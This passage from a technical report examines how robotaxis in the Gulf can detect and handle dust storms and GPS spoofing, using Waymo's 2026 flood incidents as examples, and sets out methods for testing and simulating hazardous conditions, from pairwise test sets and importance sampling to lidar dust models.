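Robotaxis in the Gulf have also had to cope with false satellite positions. The National reported that during the Iran war in 2026, satellite navigation gave wrong locations to users in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. Jamming drowns out satellite signals so that the receiver gets no position, while spoofing imitates them so that it gets a wrong one.

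Autogo says its cars constantly compare the satellite position with what their cameras and lidar detect. If the satellite position is false, the cars discard it and carry on with the other sensors. The principle is sound, because a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a satellite position that jumps by 300 metres in that time must be wrong.

A slow error is harder to catch. If the false position drifts by 10 centimetres a second (an illustrative figure), no single step looks suspicious, but after a minute the error is 6 metres, which could be enough to put the car on the service road instead of the main road. Matching the lidar data to a map would expose the drift on a street with plenty of kerbs and buildings. A bare desert road has less to match, and thick dust hides much of that. The car can then estimate its movement from its wheels and motion sensors,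 but the estimate gets worse with distance.

Autogo has not published how accurate its positioning remains during interference, or how long a car can drive without a satellite signal. Its cross-checking also doesn't correct the location given by the passenger's phone, so the robotaxi may go to the wrong pick-up point.

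## Recognising unsafe conditions and stopping safely

A robotaxi can wait out the worst dust storms, as human drivers do, and an operator can keep its whole fleet parked. But the system has to notice in time that it should slow down or stop, and then do it.

A car that fails to recognise that it has left its operational design domain may still seem to be driving normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that can still drive outside this domain but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the actions that bring it to a safe stop. If a part then fails, whether the car can stop safely may depend on luck.

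### Weather alerts and fleet suspension

Forecasters can often predict a shamal a day or more ahead, which gives the operator time to reduce the fleet or suspend service before the dust arrives. Waymo says it monitors forecasts, official alerts and live weather, and adjusts its operations in response (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

Forecasts are less useful for a wall of dust that a thunderstorm raises within minutes. They also cover large areas, and the airport may report 3 km of visibility while a street beside a building site has 100 metres (illustrative figures). Suspending the service also takes time, because cars already carrying passengers have to finish their trips or find somewhere to let people out. The car therefore needs its own way of recognising dust.

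### Measuring visibility from the car

A camera can estimate visibility from the contrast of objects at known distances. If the map shows a dark lamp post 100 metres ahead and the camera records 14 per cent of its clear-air contrast, visibility is about 200 metres. A lidar can measure how much light nearby dust reflects back, or count the mapped posts and signs it fails to detect.

Airborne dust and a dirty lens both reduce contrast, but dust in the air hides distant objects more, while a dirty lens affects near and far objects alike. The software has to distinguish the two because washing the lens fixes only the dirt on it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla shows that such monitoring can fail.

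The car also has to convert visibility into a detection range, the distance at which it reliably detects the road users it must avoid. A lidar may detect a reflective sign much farther away than a pedestrian in dark clothes, and the car should base its speed on the distance at which it can detect the pedestrian.

### The speed limit set by sight

A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. This gives a simple condition:

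speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) ≤ detection range

Suppose the detection range is 50 metres, the system reacts in 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 5 m/s². At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres before it starts braking and 40 metres while braking, so 72 km/h is the limit. If sand on the road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 57 km/h. The table gives the limits for other detection ranges, using the same reaction time. All its inputs are illustrative.

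| Detection range | Limit when braking at 5 m/s² | Limit when braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 49 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 83 km/h |

In this example, sand on the road matters much more than a slow computer. An extra 0.1 seconds of processing time lowers the 72 km/h limit only to about 70.

The formula assumes a stationary obstacle in the car's path. If another car is approaching in the same lane at the same speed, each has only half the distance to stop. With a detection range of 50 metres, the limit would fall from 72 km/h to 49. The formula also does not account for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at the last moment.

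### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A visibility monitor measures a hazard that engineers have anticipated. Developers can also add a detector for unfamiliar input, which estimates how much the current sensor data differ from the training data. Some detectors use the driving network's confidence and raise an alarm when it is low. Others compare the network's internal representation of an image with those of the training images and raise an alarm if even the closest match is very different.

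A car needs an out-of-distribution detector even if it checks the weather against its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains why, using the example of a network that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may have had too few examples to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough examples. In the Gulf, a car might be within its visibility limit but surrounded by orange light that rarely appears in its training images.

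In OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that compares many of these detectors on ordinary photographs, they are much better at recognising images of unrelated subjects than images that differ only slightly from the training data. Thin dust on a familiar street is closer to the harder case. A model's confidence is also unreliable. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues found that their lidar models confidently gave familiar labels to unfamiliar objects.

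*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores another approach that uses vision-language models, which process images and text together. The models describe driving scenes in terms taken partly from ISO 34503, an international standard for describing operational design domains. An answer such as "dust" is easier to check against the stated limits than an unfamiliarity score. But it doesn't give the distance at which the car can detect a pedestrian, so the car would still need to measure visibility.

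False alarms are a serious problem because dust is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that dust is present in 1 per cent of driving minutes, and a detector flags 95 per cent of the dusty minutes and 5 per cent of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would correctly flag 95 dusty minutes and wrongly flag 495 clear ones. About five in six alarms would be false, so a car that stopped at every alarm would usually be stopping unnecessarily.

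A detector that flags unfamiliar input may raise an alarm at a new building that the car can drive past safely. Missing a real danger is worse, and retraining can cause it. If a developer adds thousands of dust images to the training data, dust becomes familiar and the alarms may stop, even if the network still misses pedestrians in it. The developer therefore has to test the detector again after every retraining and compare its alarms with what the car failed to detect.

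No robotaxi operator in the Gulf appears to have published results for such a detector in dust.

### Slowing down or stopping

A self-driving car can respond to worsening conditions in stages. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) discusses research in which monitoring triggers restricted driving before normal driving becomes unsafe. In thickening dust, a robotaxi might first slow to a speed that suits how far it can see, then avoid fast roads and U-turns, and finally look for a place to stop.

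Dust often comes in gusts, so a single visibility threshold could make the car stop and start repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* mentions this rapid switching but leaves its analysis to future work. Engineers usually prevent such switching by setting two thresholds. For example, the car might stop when visibility falls below 200 metres and resume only after it has stayed above 400 metres for ten minutes (illustrative figures).

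A car stopped in a traffic lane is a serious hazard in dust. As an illustration, suppose a driver behind is travelling at 80 km/h and cannot see the stopped robotaxi until it is 50 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², the car will still be moving at about 58 km/h when it hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi were moving at 40 km/h, the same driver could slow to its speed with about 24 metres to spare. It may therefore be safer for the robotaxi to continue slowly to the next exit, as long as it can still detect what is ahead.

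The best light setting for a stopped car depends on where it has stopped. Drivers caught in an Arizona dust storm should pull over and turn off their headlights so that others don't follow them, according to Phoenix New Times' *Waymo records apocalyptic drive through epic Phoenix haboob* (2025). A robotaxi parked well off the road with its hazard lights flashing might attract other cars in the same way, but one stopped in a traffic lane needs its lights on to be seen. A developer should test both cases.

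A storm can also stop many cars at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes two mass stoppages with other causes. A power cut in San Francisco in 2025 left Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets, and in April 2026 at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city. Dubai had 48 robotaxis operating in August. Suppose, for illustration, that eight remote assistants each needed two minutes per car. If all 48 cars stopped in dust, the last ones would wait ten minutes before anyone began to help them.

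### Waymo in Phoenix dust storms

Waymo said in *Getting to know our neighbors in the Valley of the Sun* (2016) that a car meeting a haboob, or large dust storm, should pull over and wait for it to pass. The car's sensors would keep recording the dust while it waited.

In a 2019 post, Waymo wrote that it was designing its system to use radar and lidar to help detect other road users in a haboob when the cameras could not see far. It also wrote that cars should detect sudden extreme weather and stop safely if the weather would make driving unsafe.

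A haboob covered much of the Phoenix area on 25 August 2025 and grounded flights at the airport. A time-lapse video of a Waymo car driving through it appeared online the next day. Phoenix New Times reports that the sky turned from beige to dark orange and the car stopped at a fallen tree, then drove around it. The article attributes the video to Waymo, but the embedded post is under a Reddit user's name.

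The video is good evidence that one car kept driving in visible dust and got past one large obstacle. It doesn't measure visibility, and because it is a time-lapse, viewers can't judge how fast the car was going or how hard it braked. They also can't tell whether remote staff helped, whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian outside the picture, or how many other Waymo cars pulled over. People are also more likely to share footage of a dramatic drive than of a car waiting in a car park.

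The video also doesn't prove that Waymo changed its policy. The car may have kept going because the dust was too thin to make it stop. Waymo has not published the dust level at which its cars stop, so Gulf developers can't compare it with the dust their own cars will meet.

### The floods of 2026

Waymo's best-documented weather failures involve water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, and nobody was hurt.

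The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected systems. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, notes that the final remedy was still in development and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Waymo doesn't appear to have published that report.

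The restrictions didn't prevent another failure. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts about possible flash flooding to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before any alert was issued, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

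Other cars had trouble in the same storm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that only one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. One of the newspaper's journalists was riding in a car that drove through several flooded streets before leaving her stranded. WSB-TV's *Waymos back online in Atlanta after flooding, safety concerns* (2026) reports that some cars stopped because they could not determine the depth of the water.

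Reports differ on how many cities lost their service, mainly because the number grew:

- Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026), dated 22 May, counts two. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and Atlanta was the second.
- TTNews counts five, because Waymo said on 21 May that it had also halted service in Austin, Dallas and Houston.
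- Semafor counts six on 25 May. AccuWeather names the sixth as Nashville, but notes that service had already resumed in some of the cities.

Waymo also suspended freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami that week, but because of construction zones rather than flooding. Service in Atlanta resumed on 27 May. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that service had resumed in all the paused cities, while CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service* reported that the Texas cities would resume as the weather allowed.

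Some press accounts give a cause that the public record does not confirm. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* says the software had no rule for stopping at water, but NHTSA's recall report describes only the car's behaviour and leaves the field for its cause blank. The article also dates the interim update to less than two weeks before the Atlanta storm, while NHTSA's documents date it to 20 April, a month before the storm.

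Waymo had more warning of a storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another became disabled elsewhere in the city. Reducing the fleet meant fewer cars could get stuck, but those still on the road had to cope with the water.

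The floods exposed two weaknesses that could also matter in dust. In San Antonio, the car detected the hazard but did not stop, so a visibility monitor helps only if the planner responds to it correctly. In Atlanta, the hazard arrived before the official alert, as a sudden wall of dust could in the Gulf. But dust also impairs the sensors needed to detect it, and it is harder to avoid by changing the map because it can cover any street, whereas water collects in low places.

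### Testing the warning and the stop

A developer should test each step from the change in weather to the car stopping safely. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument into these steps, and calls for evidence that the car classifies the conditions correctly, recognises when they are outside its domain, and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

To count missed alarms, testers need an independent measurement of visibility along the route and the car's detection range at that visibility. A missed alarm occurs when the car drives faster than that range allows and its monitor gives no warning. Testers should count missed alarms per hour of driving in dust. Five missed alarms in 10,000 hours of driving is one every 2,000 hours, but if only ten of those hours were dusty, the rate in dust is one every two hours (illustrative figures).

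A false stop is one the car makes when it could have continued safely. Testers should count false stops in clear air as well as in light haze, low sun and fog. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false stops but usually increases missed alarms, so a developer that reports only one of the two rates can make almost any monitor look good.

Warning time is the time between the alarm and the moment conditions become unsafe. For illustration, suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h detects a wall of dust 1 km away that is approaching at 50 km/h. They will meet in 33 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to confirm the dust and the car needs 20 seconds to reach a lay-by, it has 8 seconds to spare. A monitor that measures only the air around the car would give no warning before the dust arrived.

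*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* also suggests tracking how often a minimal risk manoeuvre, once triggered, brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This rate leaves out cases where the car should have started the manoeuvre but didn't. A stop in the fast lane of a desert highway could also count as a success. Testers should therefore record where each car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether drivers behind had to brake hard or swerve.

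They should also test the layers together on the same storms because, as with cameras and lidar, a second layer helps little if it fails at the same time as the first. A sudden wall of dust, for example, is hard to forecast and also gives the car little time to react.

Repairs need the same testing. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix for cars that failed to stop for school buses. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after it was installed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A Gulf operator that updates its cars after a bad stop in dust would need results from later storms, and might have to wait months for them.

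## Choosing which conditions to test

Developers can't schedule dust storms, so they have to test most dusty conditions in simulation or on a track. "Drives safely in dust" is too vague to test, because it leaves out how thick the dust is, how fast the car is going and who is crossing the road.

### From a promise to a concrete test

A developer can start from ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which groups the attributes of an operational design domain under three headings. Scenery includes roundabouts and road surfaces; environmental conditions include air temperature, wind, particulates and illumination; and dynamic elements are the road users and the vehicle.

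ISO also defines a target operational domain, the set of real conditions a car may meet where it will operate. In the Gulf, this includes thick dust, even if the car isn't designed to drive in it. Tests therefore have to cover conditions inside the design domain, at its boundary and outside it. If the design domain ends at a visibility of 200 metres (an illustrative limit), a test at 500 metres shows whether the car drives well, and a test at 100 metres shows whether it detects that it should stop.

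ISO names four levels of detail for a scenario. Take a pedestrian who crosses near a roundabout as visibility falls:

- The functional scenario is that description in ordinary words.
- The abstract scenario puts it in a form that software can read, for example by stating that the pedestrian leaves the kerb after the car has left the roundabout.
- The logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as visibility from 100 to 2,000 metres.
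- The concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that a simulator can run it.

The table sets out ten parameters for this crossing, with five values each. All the values are illustrative.

| Parameter | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Visibility at the start | 2,000, 1,000, 500, 200, 100 m |
| Time for visibility to halve | no change, 10 min, 3 min, 1 min, 20 s |
| Wind speed | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 km/h |
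| Air temperature | 15, 25, 35, 42, 49°C |
| Sun's height above the horizon | night, 5°, 20°, 45°, 80° |
| Braking possible with sand on the road | 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 m/s² |
| Car's speed | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian's clothing | white, black, sand-coloured, patterned, high-visibility |
| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 m/s |
| Car's distance when the pedestrian steps out | 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 m |

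Some failures occur only when several conditions coincide. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, reacts in 0.5 seconds and is 30 metres away when a pedestrian steps out. It needs 13 metres to stop on a clean road and 26 on the sandiest one, so it stops in time on both if it detects the pedestrian at once. Now suppose that detection is delayed until the pedestrian is 25 metres away, but only if thick dust and black clothes are combined. With that delay, the car still stops in time on the clean road, but on the sandy road it hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h.

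Other combinations are impossible for any car to handle. At 60 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs about 26 metres to stop even on a clean road, so it can't stop in time to avoid a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that critical test cases must be ones the vehicle can handle. A developer should leave the impossible cases out of the failure count, but these cases may still show that the car should leave the roundabout more slowly.

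### Known and unknown hazards

The car in this example hits someone even though nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from gaps in the specification or limits in what the system can do (ISO, 2022). A triggering condition is whatever exposes the weakness, here the combination of dust, clothing and sand. The draft standard lists weather among the outside causes of hazardous events (ISO, 2021).

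The standard divides scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as evaluating and reducing the risk in areas 2 and 3. The table applies the four areas to the pedestrian crossing.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: white clothes in light dust, where tests show that the car stops | Area 2: black clothes, thick dust and a sandy road, where engineers know that the car may not stop |
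| Unknown | Area 4: a combination nobody has considered, which the car would handle | Area 3: a combination nobody has considered, in which the car would hit the pedestrian |

The same crossing can change areas as engineers learn about it and modify the car. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the usual path. When a simulation exposes a previously unknown failure, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers then reduce the risk, perhaps by lowering the speed limit in dust, and move the scenario to area 1 once they have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

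### How often each condition occurs

To estimate how often the car would fail, the developer also has to know how often each set of conditions occurs. Weather stations supply much of this data. A typical airport reports visibility, wind and temperature at least hourly, with a code that distinguishes dust from fog. The developer can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and location.

Multiplying the separate frequencies of dust, wind, heat and sunlight gives the wrong frequency for their combinations, because these conditions are connected. The summer shamal, for example, raises dust and usually blows hardest by day. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of hours are dusty, 5 per cent are windy, and 60 per cent of the dusty hours are also windy. Dust and wind would then coincide for about 53 hours a year, but multiplying their separate frequencies would give only about 4. Multiplying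 would also overstate the frequency of combinations that hardly ever happen, such as 49°C before dawn.

A simple way to avoid both errors is to draw whole hours from the record. If the simulation draws 3 p.m. on a particular day in July, it uses the visibility, wind, temperature and sun from that hour together. Some other parameters need to depend on the weather too, since sand is more likely to lie on the road after a windy day.

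Ten years of hourly reports cover 87,600 hours. If 1 per cent of them were dusty, that would be 876 hours, but the hours within a storm resemble each other. If the average storm lasts six hours, the record contains only about 146 storms, and the thickest dust may come from a handful of them. The developer should also weight each hour by the number of trips its taxis would make then, because a storm at 4 a.m. affects fewer trips than one at 6 p.m.

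Airport records also miss some of the dust that a taxi meets:

- Local dust, such as that from a building site, may never reach the airport.
- Hourly reports can't show how fast visibility fell. A drop from 2 km to 200 metres may take an hour or three minutes, and the car's warning time depends on which.
- Many airports report the visibility that applies over at least half the horizon, which can hide a bank of dust in one direction.
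- Instruments above head height can miss sand that blows close to the ground and hides a pedestrian's legs.

To measure how visibility on the service area's roads differs from visibility at the airport, a developer could place sensors beside the roads for a dusty season and compare their minute-by-minute readings with the airport's.

### Full grids and pairwise sets

The most thorough way to use the parameter table is to run every combination of its values. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each simulation took one minute, for illustration, running them all would take one computer more than 18 years, or a thousand computers about a week. A large developer could do that once, but every further parameter with five values would multiply the time by five. Running every combination would still miss conditions between the chosen values, such as a visibility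 of 150 metres.

A pairwise set is much smaller because it only has to include each pair of values, such as 200 metres of visibility with black clothes, in at least one test. Any two parameters with five values each have 25 combinations, and each test covers one of them, so the set needs at least 25 tests. Ten parameters need somewhat more, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six parameters. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, but software can find a set of a few dozen tests.

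The set should leave out combinations that can't occur, such as the year's highest temperature at night. This can shrink it further. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which 9 of the 34 valid tests cover every valid pair.

Evidence for testing conditions in pairs comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that the institute's studies from 1999 to 2004 traced most failures to one or two parameters, and all or nearly all to six or fewer. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough, because many failures occur only when more than two conditions combine.

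The collision on the sandy road is one of these. Visibility, clothing and sand have 125 combinations, and a set of 40 tests can include at most 40 of them. The set may contain thick dust with black clothes, thick dust with a sandy road, and black clothes with a sandy road, without containing all three at once. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests, which is still few enough to run easily in simulation. It is also unclear whether NIST's pattern holds for neural networks, which can fail on a particular shade of orange or an odd shadow that no parameter describes.

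A single run per combination can also miss a failure that occurs only one time in ten. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore requires a minimum number of tests in each chosen group of conditions. It also adds tests at the boundaries of each range and of every combination of two or three influential factors.

Engineers can't calculate a crash rate from pairwise test results, because the test set includes rare conditions far more often than they occur on the road. If 4 of 40 tests fail, that doesn't mean the car would hit one pedestrian in ten. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a way to take real-world frequencies into account. Engineers first use combinatorial testing to choose an interval for each parameter, then draw exact values from within those intervals, often according to how common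 the values are in reality.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a crash rate without simulating millions of uneventful crossings. The developer deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for this in the calculation:

failure probability ≈ (1 / N) × Σ fail(x) × p(x) / q(x)

N is the number of simulations, and x is one concrete scenario. The term fail(x) is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often the scenario occurs in reality, and q(x) is how often the developer simulates it. The ratio p(x)/q(x) resembles the importance weights that adapt old driving data to a new region, except that here the developer chooses q.

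Suppose that one crossing in 10,000 is in thick dust, but the developer puts thick dust in half of 1,000 simulations. Each failure in dust then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the car fails in 50 of the 500 dusty runs and in none of the clear ones, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000 crossings. With ordinary random sampling, the developer would need an average of 100,000 simulations to see one failure.

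The estimate can be wrong if the car also fails in conditions the developer has hardly tested. Suppose the car hits one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air, perhaps because of low sun. In that case, 500 clear runs have a 95 per cent chance of containing no such failure, which would leave the estimate at one in 100,000. The true rate would be about eleven times higher, because nearly all crossings are in clear air. If one of the clear runs did fail, it would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate to about one in 500, which is far too high. A developer should therefore check how much the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted runs, and should never set q to zero for a scenario in which the car could fail.

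Errors in the weather record also distort the estimated failure rate. If dust is ten times as common at street level as the airport record suggests, the estimated rate of dust failures will be a tenth of the true rate, however many simulations the developer runs.

### Searching for rare failures

To sample dangerous conditions more often, a developer has to know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for them. A program disturbs the simulation at each moment, for instance by adding errors to the car's perception data, and scores higher the closer the car comes to a collision. It loses points for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most probable way to make the car fail. At the roundabout, it might find that a two-second gust of dust is enough to cause a failure if it arrives just as the car accelerates out of the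 exit.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planner of a commercial self-driving lorry. The developer, Torc Robotics, supported the work and employs three of the researchers. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry, and the search adds errors to that vehicle's position as perceived by the lorry. The researchers also tested diffusion-based sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative network on the errors that brought the lorry closest to a collision.

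| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision, excluding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Each of the two searches had 1,000 training runs before these tests. A simple driver model that researchers often use as a baseline collided in 40.1 per cent of random runs, so the commercial planner was much harder to make crash.

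The 94.6 per cent measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not how often the lorry would crash on a road. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, a problem called mode collapse. At the roundabout, such a search might find hundreds of versions of the same late detection without revealing that the car also brakes for phantom obstacles. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions (nine), but they were more varied and resulted from more probable errors. Warner and colleagues judged that the lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and attributed the other five to the planner.

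Warner and colleagues assumed that position errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors. They treated this curve as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would produce. A search designed for Gulf conditions would also need to include the missed pedestrians and phantom obstacles that dust can cause. The study used only simulation and didn't estimate the lorry's actual probability of failure.

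Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into more common steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the car passes within 3 metres of a pedestrian in one run out of ten, comes within 1 metre in a tenth of those runs, and hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those. The probability of a collision is then one in 1,000. The simulator can start each stage from the runs that came closest to a collision in the previous stage. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners already use similar techniques, but consider scenarios with many parameters a key limitation.

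These methods work best together. A developer could begin with two- and three-way sets to find weaknesses across the whole table, then use adaptive stress testing around the worst results, and finally use importance sampling to estimate how much those failures add to the crash rate.

### What a coverage percentage leaves out

Developers often summarise a test set by its coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026) defines coverage of a single attribute as the number of categories the tests include divided by the number listed for that attribute. The percentage therefore depends on which categories the people who wrote the list thought of.

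A pairwise test set for the ten parameters at the roundabout covers all 1,125 pairs of values, or 100 per cent. If an engineer then adds dirt on the camera lens as an eleventh parameter with five levels, the total rises to 1,375 pairs. The existing tests all used a clean lens, so they cover only 50 of the 250 new pairs, and coverage falls to 85 per cent. A developer that never thought of dirty lenses could still report 100 per cent for the same car and tests.

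*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports 100 per cent coverage under certain conditions, with more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The scenarios came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways in fine weather. Full coverage of those recordings would not show that a database covers dust or roundabouts, and the paper leaves the completeness of the data to future work. A scenario count, such as the 248 at Dubai's test centre, is even harder to interpret without a list of the scenarios.

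No list can include the unknown hazards in area 3, so developers also look for them on real roads. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found that none could replace it entirely. Road tests also need planning. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* points out that routes chosen at random are unlikely to cover roundabouts well enough, and in the Gulf they would also miss most of the dust. When a road test reveals an unlisted condition, engineers should add it to the list, even though their coverage percentage will fall.

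## Simulating dust, heat and new roads, and checking the simulation

A simulator can run a dusty crossing thousands of times in an afternoon, but the results are useful only if the car behaves as it would on a real street. The difference between its simulated and real behaviour is the simulation gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. Simulated dust that is too mild hides failures that would occur on the road and gives engineers false confidence, while dust that is too harsh raises false alarms, so engineers spend time on problems the real car doesn't have.

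Developers have four main ways to produce the sensor data:

| Method | Input | Process | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering recorded data | Camera and lidar recordings, usually from clear days | Software adds haze to the images and deletes, moves or adds lidar points | The same drive in bad weather | The car can't leave the recorded route, and the camera and lidar effects may not match |
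| Physics-based sensor model | A 3D scene, the sensor's specification and the properties of the dust | Software calculates how light travels through the dust and back | Sensor data for any route through the scene | Dust, surfaces or electronics that are simpler than the real ones |
| Reconstruction of a real drive | Recordings of one street | Software fits a 3D model to the recordings and renders it from new positions | Sensor data for routes close to the recorded one | Blurred or missing surfaces away from that route |
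| Generative world model | A short recording or a description, plus the car's actions | A neural network predicts what the sensors would record next | Video, and sometimes lidar data, of scenes nobody has recorded | Scenes that look right but break the laws of physics |

### Altering recorded data

To add dust to a clear recording, software can fade each part of the camera image according to its distance and a set visibility, then blend in the colour of the dust. For the lidar, it weakens each return, deletes those too faint to detect and adds false points near the car. It has to use the same visibility for both sensors. Otherwise, the lidar data might clearly show a pedestrian whom the dust should have hidden.

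Many tools use simpler rules. Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, delete roughly 15 to 40 per cent of the lidar points, shift the rest by a few centimetres and blank out parts of the view. This takes less than 20 milliseconds per scan, so it can run on live data. They used the method to test how well programs can track a lidar's position from its scans. In one office, a program's average error with one lidar rose from 0.19 metres at the lightest setting to 4.06 metres at the harshest. With the same program and lidar on an outdoor road, the error rose only from 0.34 to 0.48 metres. But the settings, which run from "light" to "extreme", don't correspond to specific levels of visibility, so a developer couldn't use the results to set a weather limit.

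Recorded data also don't change in response to the car's actions, so they allow only open-loop tests. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *RoboDriveVLM*. They added fog, snow and rain, but no dust, to 250 driving scenarios and scored the paths that several systems planned.

The method works well for sensor faults that developers rarely manage to record. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues can add a dirty lidar window, a misaligned radar or the effects of heat-deformed radar packaging to existing recordings. It imitates only the symptoms of a fault, so developers still need a heated chamber to find the temperature at which those symptoms appear.

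### Physics-based models and ALDUS

A physics-based model calculates what happens to each lidar pulse, including how much light the dust absorbs and how much it sends back. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) takes the rainfall rate and the lidar's range, accuracy and beam spread as inputs. It calculates the extinction coefficient using Mie theory, which is an exact solution for how a sphere scatters light and so suits water droplets better than irregular grains of dust.

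In *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to model the spray that wheels throw up on a wet road. They treated every droplet as a sphere 1 millimetre across, although most real ones measure between 0.2 and 6 millimetres, and removed each droplet after 1.5 seconds in the air. A developer could adapt this approach to a lorry driving over loose sand. But fine dust stays in the air much longer than spray, so the simulator would have to track far more particles.

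Hadj-Bachir and colleagues, from the simulation company ESI Group and Volvo Autonomous Solutions, began building ALDUS (Automotive LIDAR DUSt) with an experiment in a garage. They placed a car 16 metres and a truck 40 metres from two lidars, an Ouster OS-1 and a Velodyne VLP-16. They released artificial dust made of flour, cement or calcium carbonate, and varied the size, density and distance of the cloud. The results they show are for a cloud 6 metres from the lidar.

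The lidar still detected both vehicles through a thin dust cloud and picked up little backscatter, the light reflected from the dust. A dense cloud hid both vehicles completely. Backscatter was strongest from the side of the cloud facing the lidar and weakened when the cloud was farther away. In a dust storm, there is no clean air between the lidar and the dust, so the strongest backscatter should come from just outside the sensor window.

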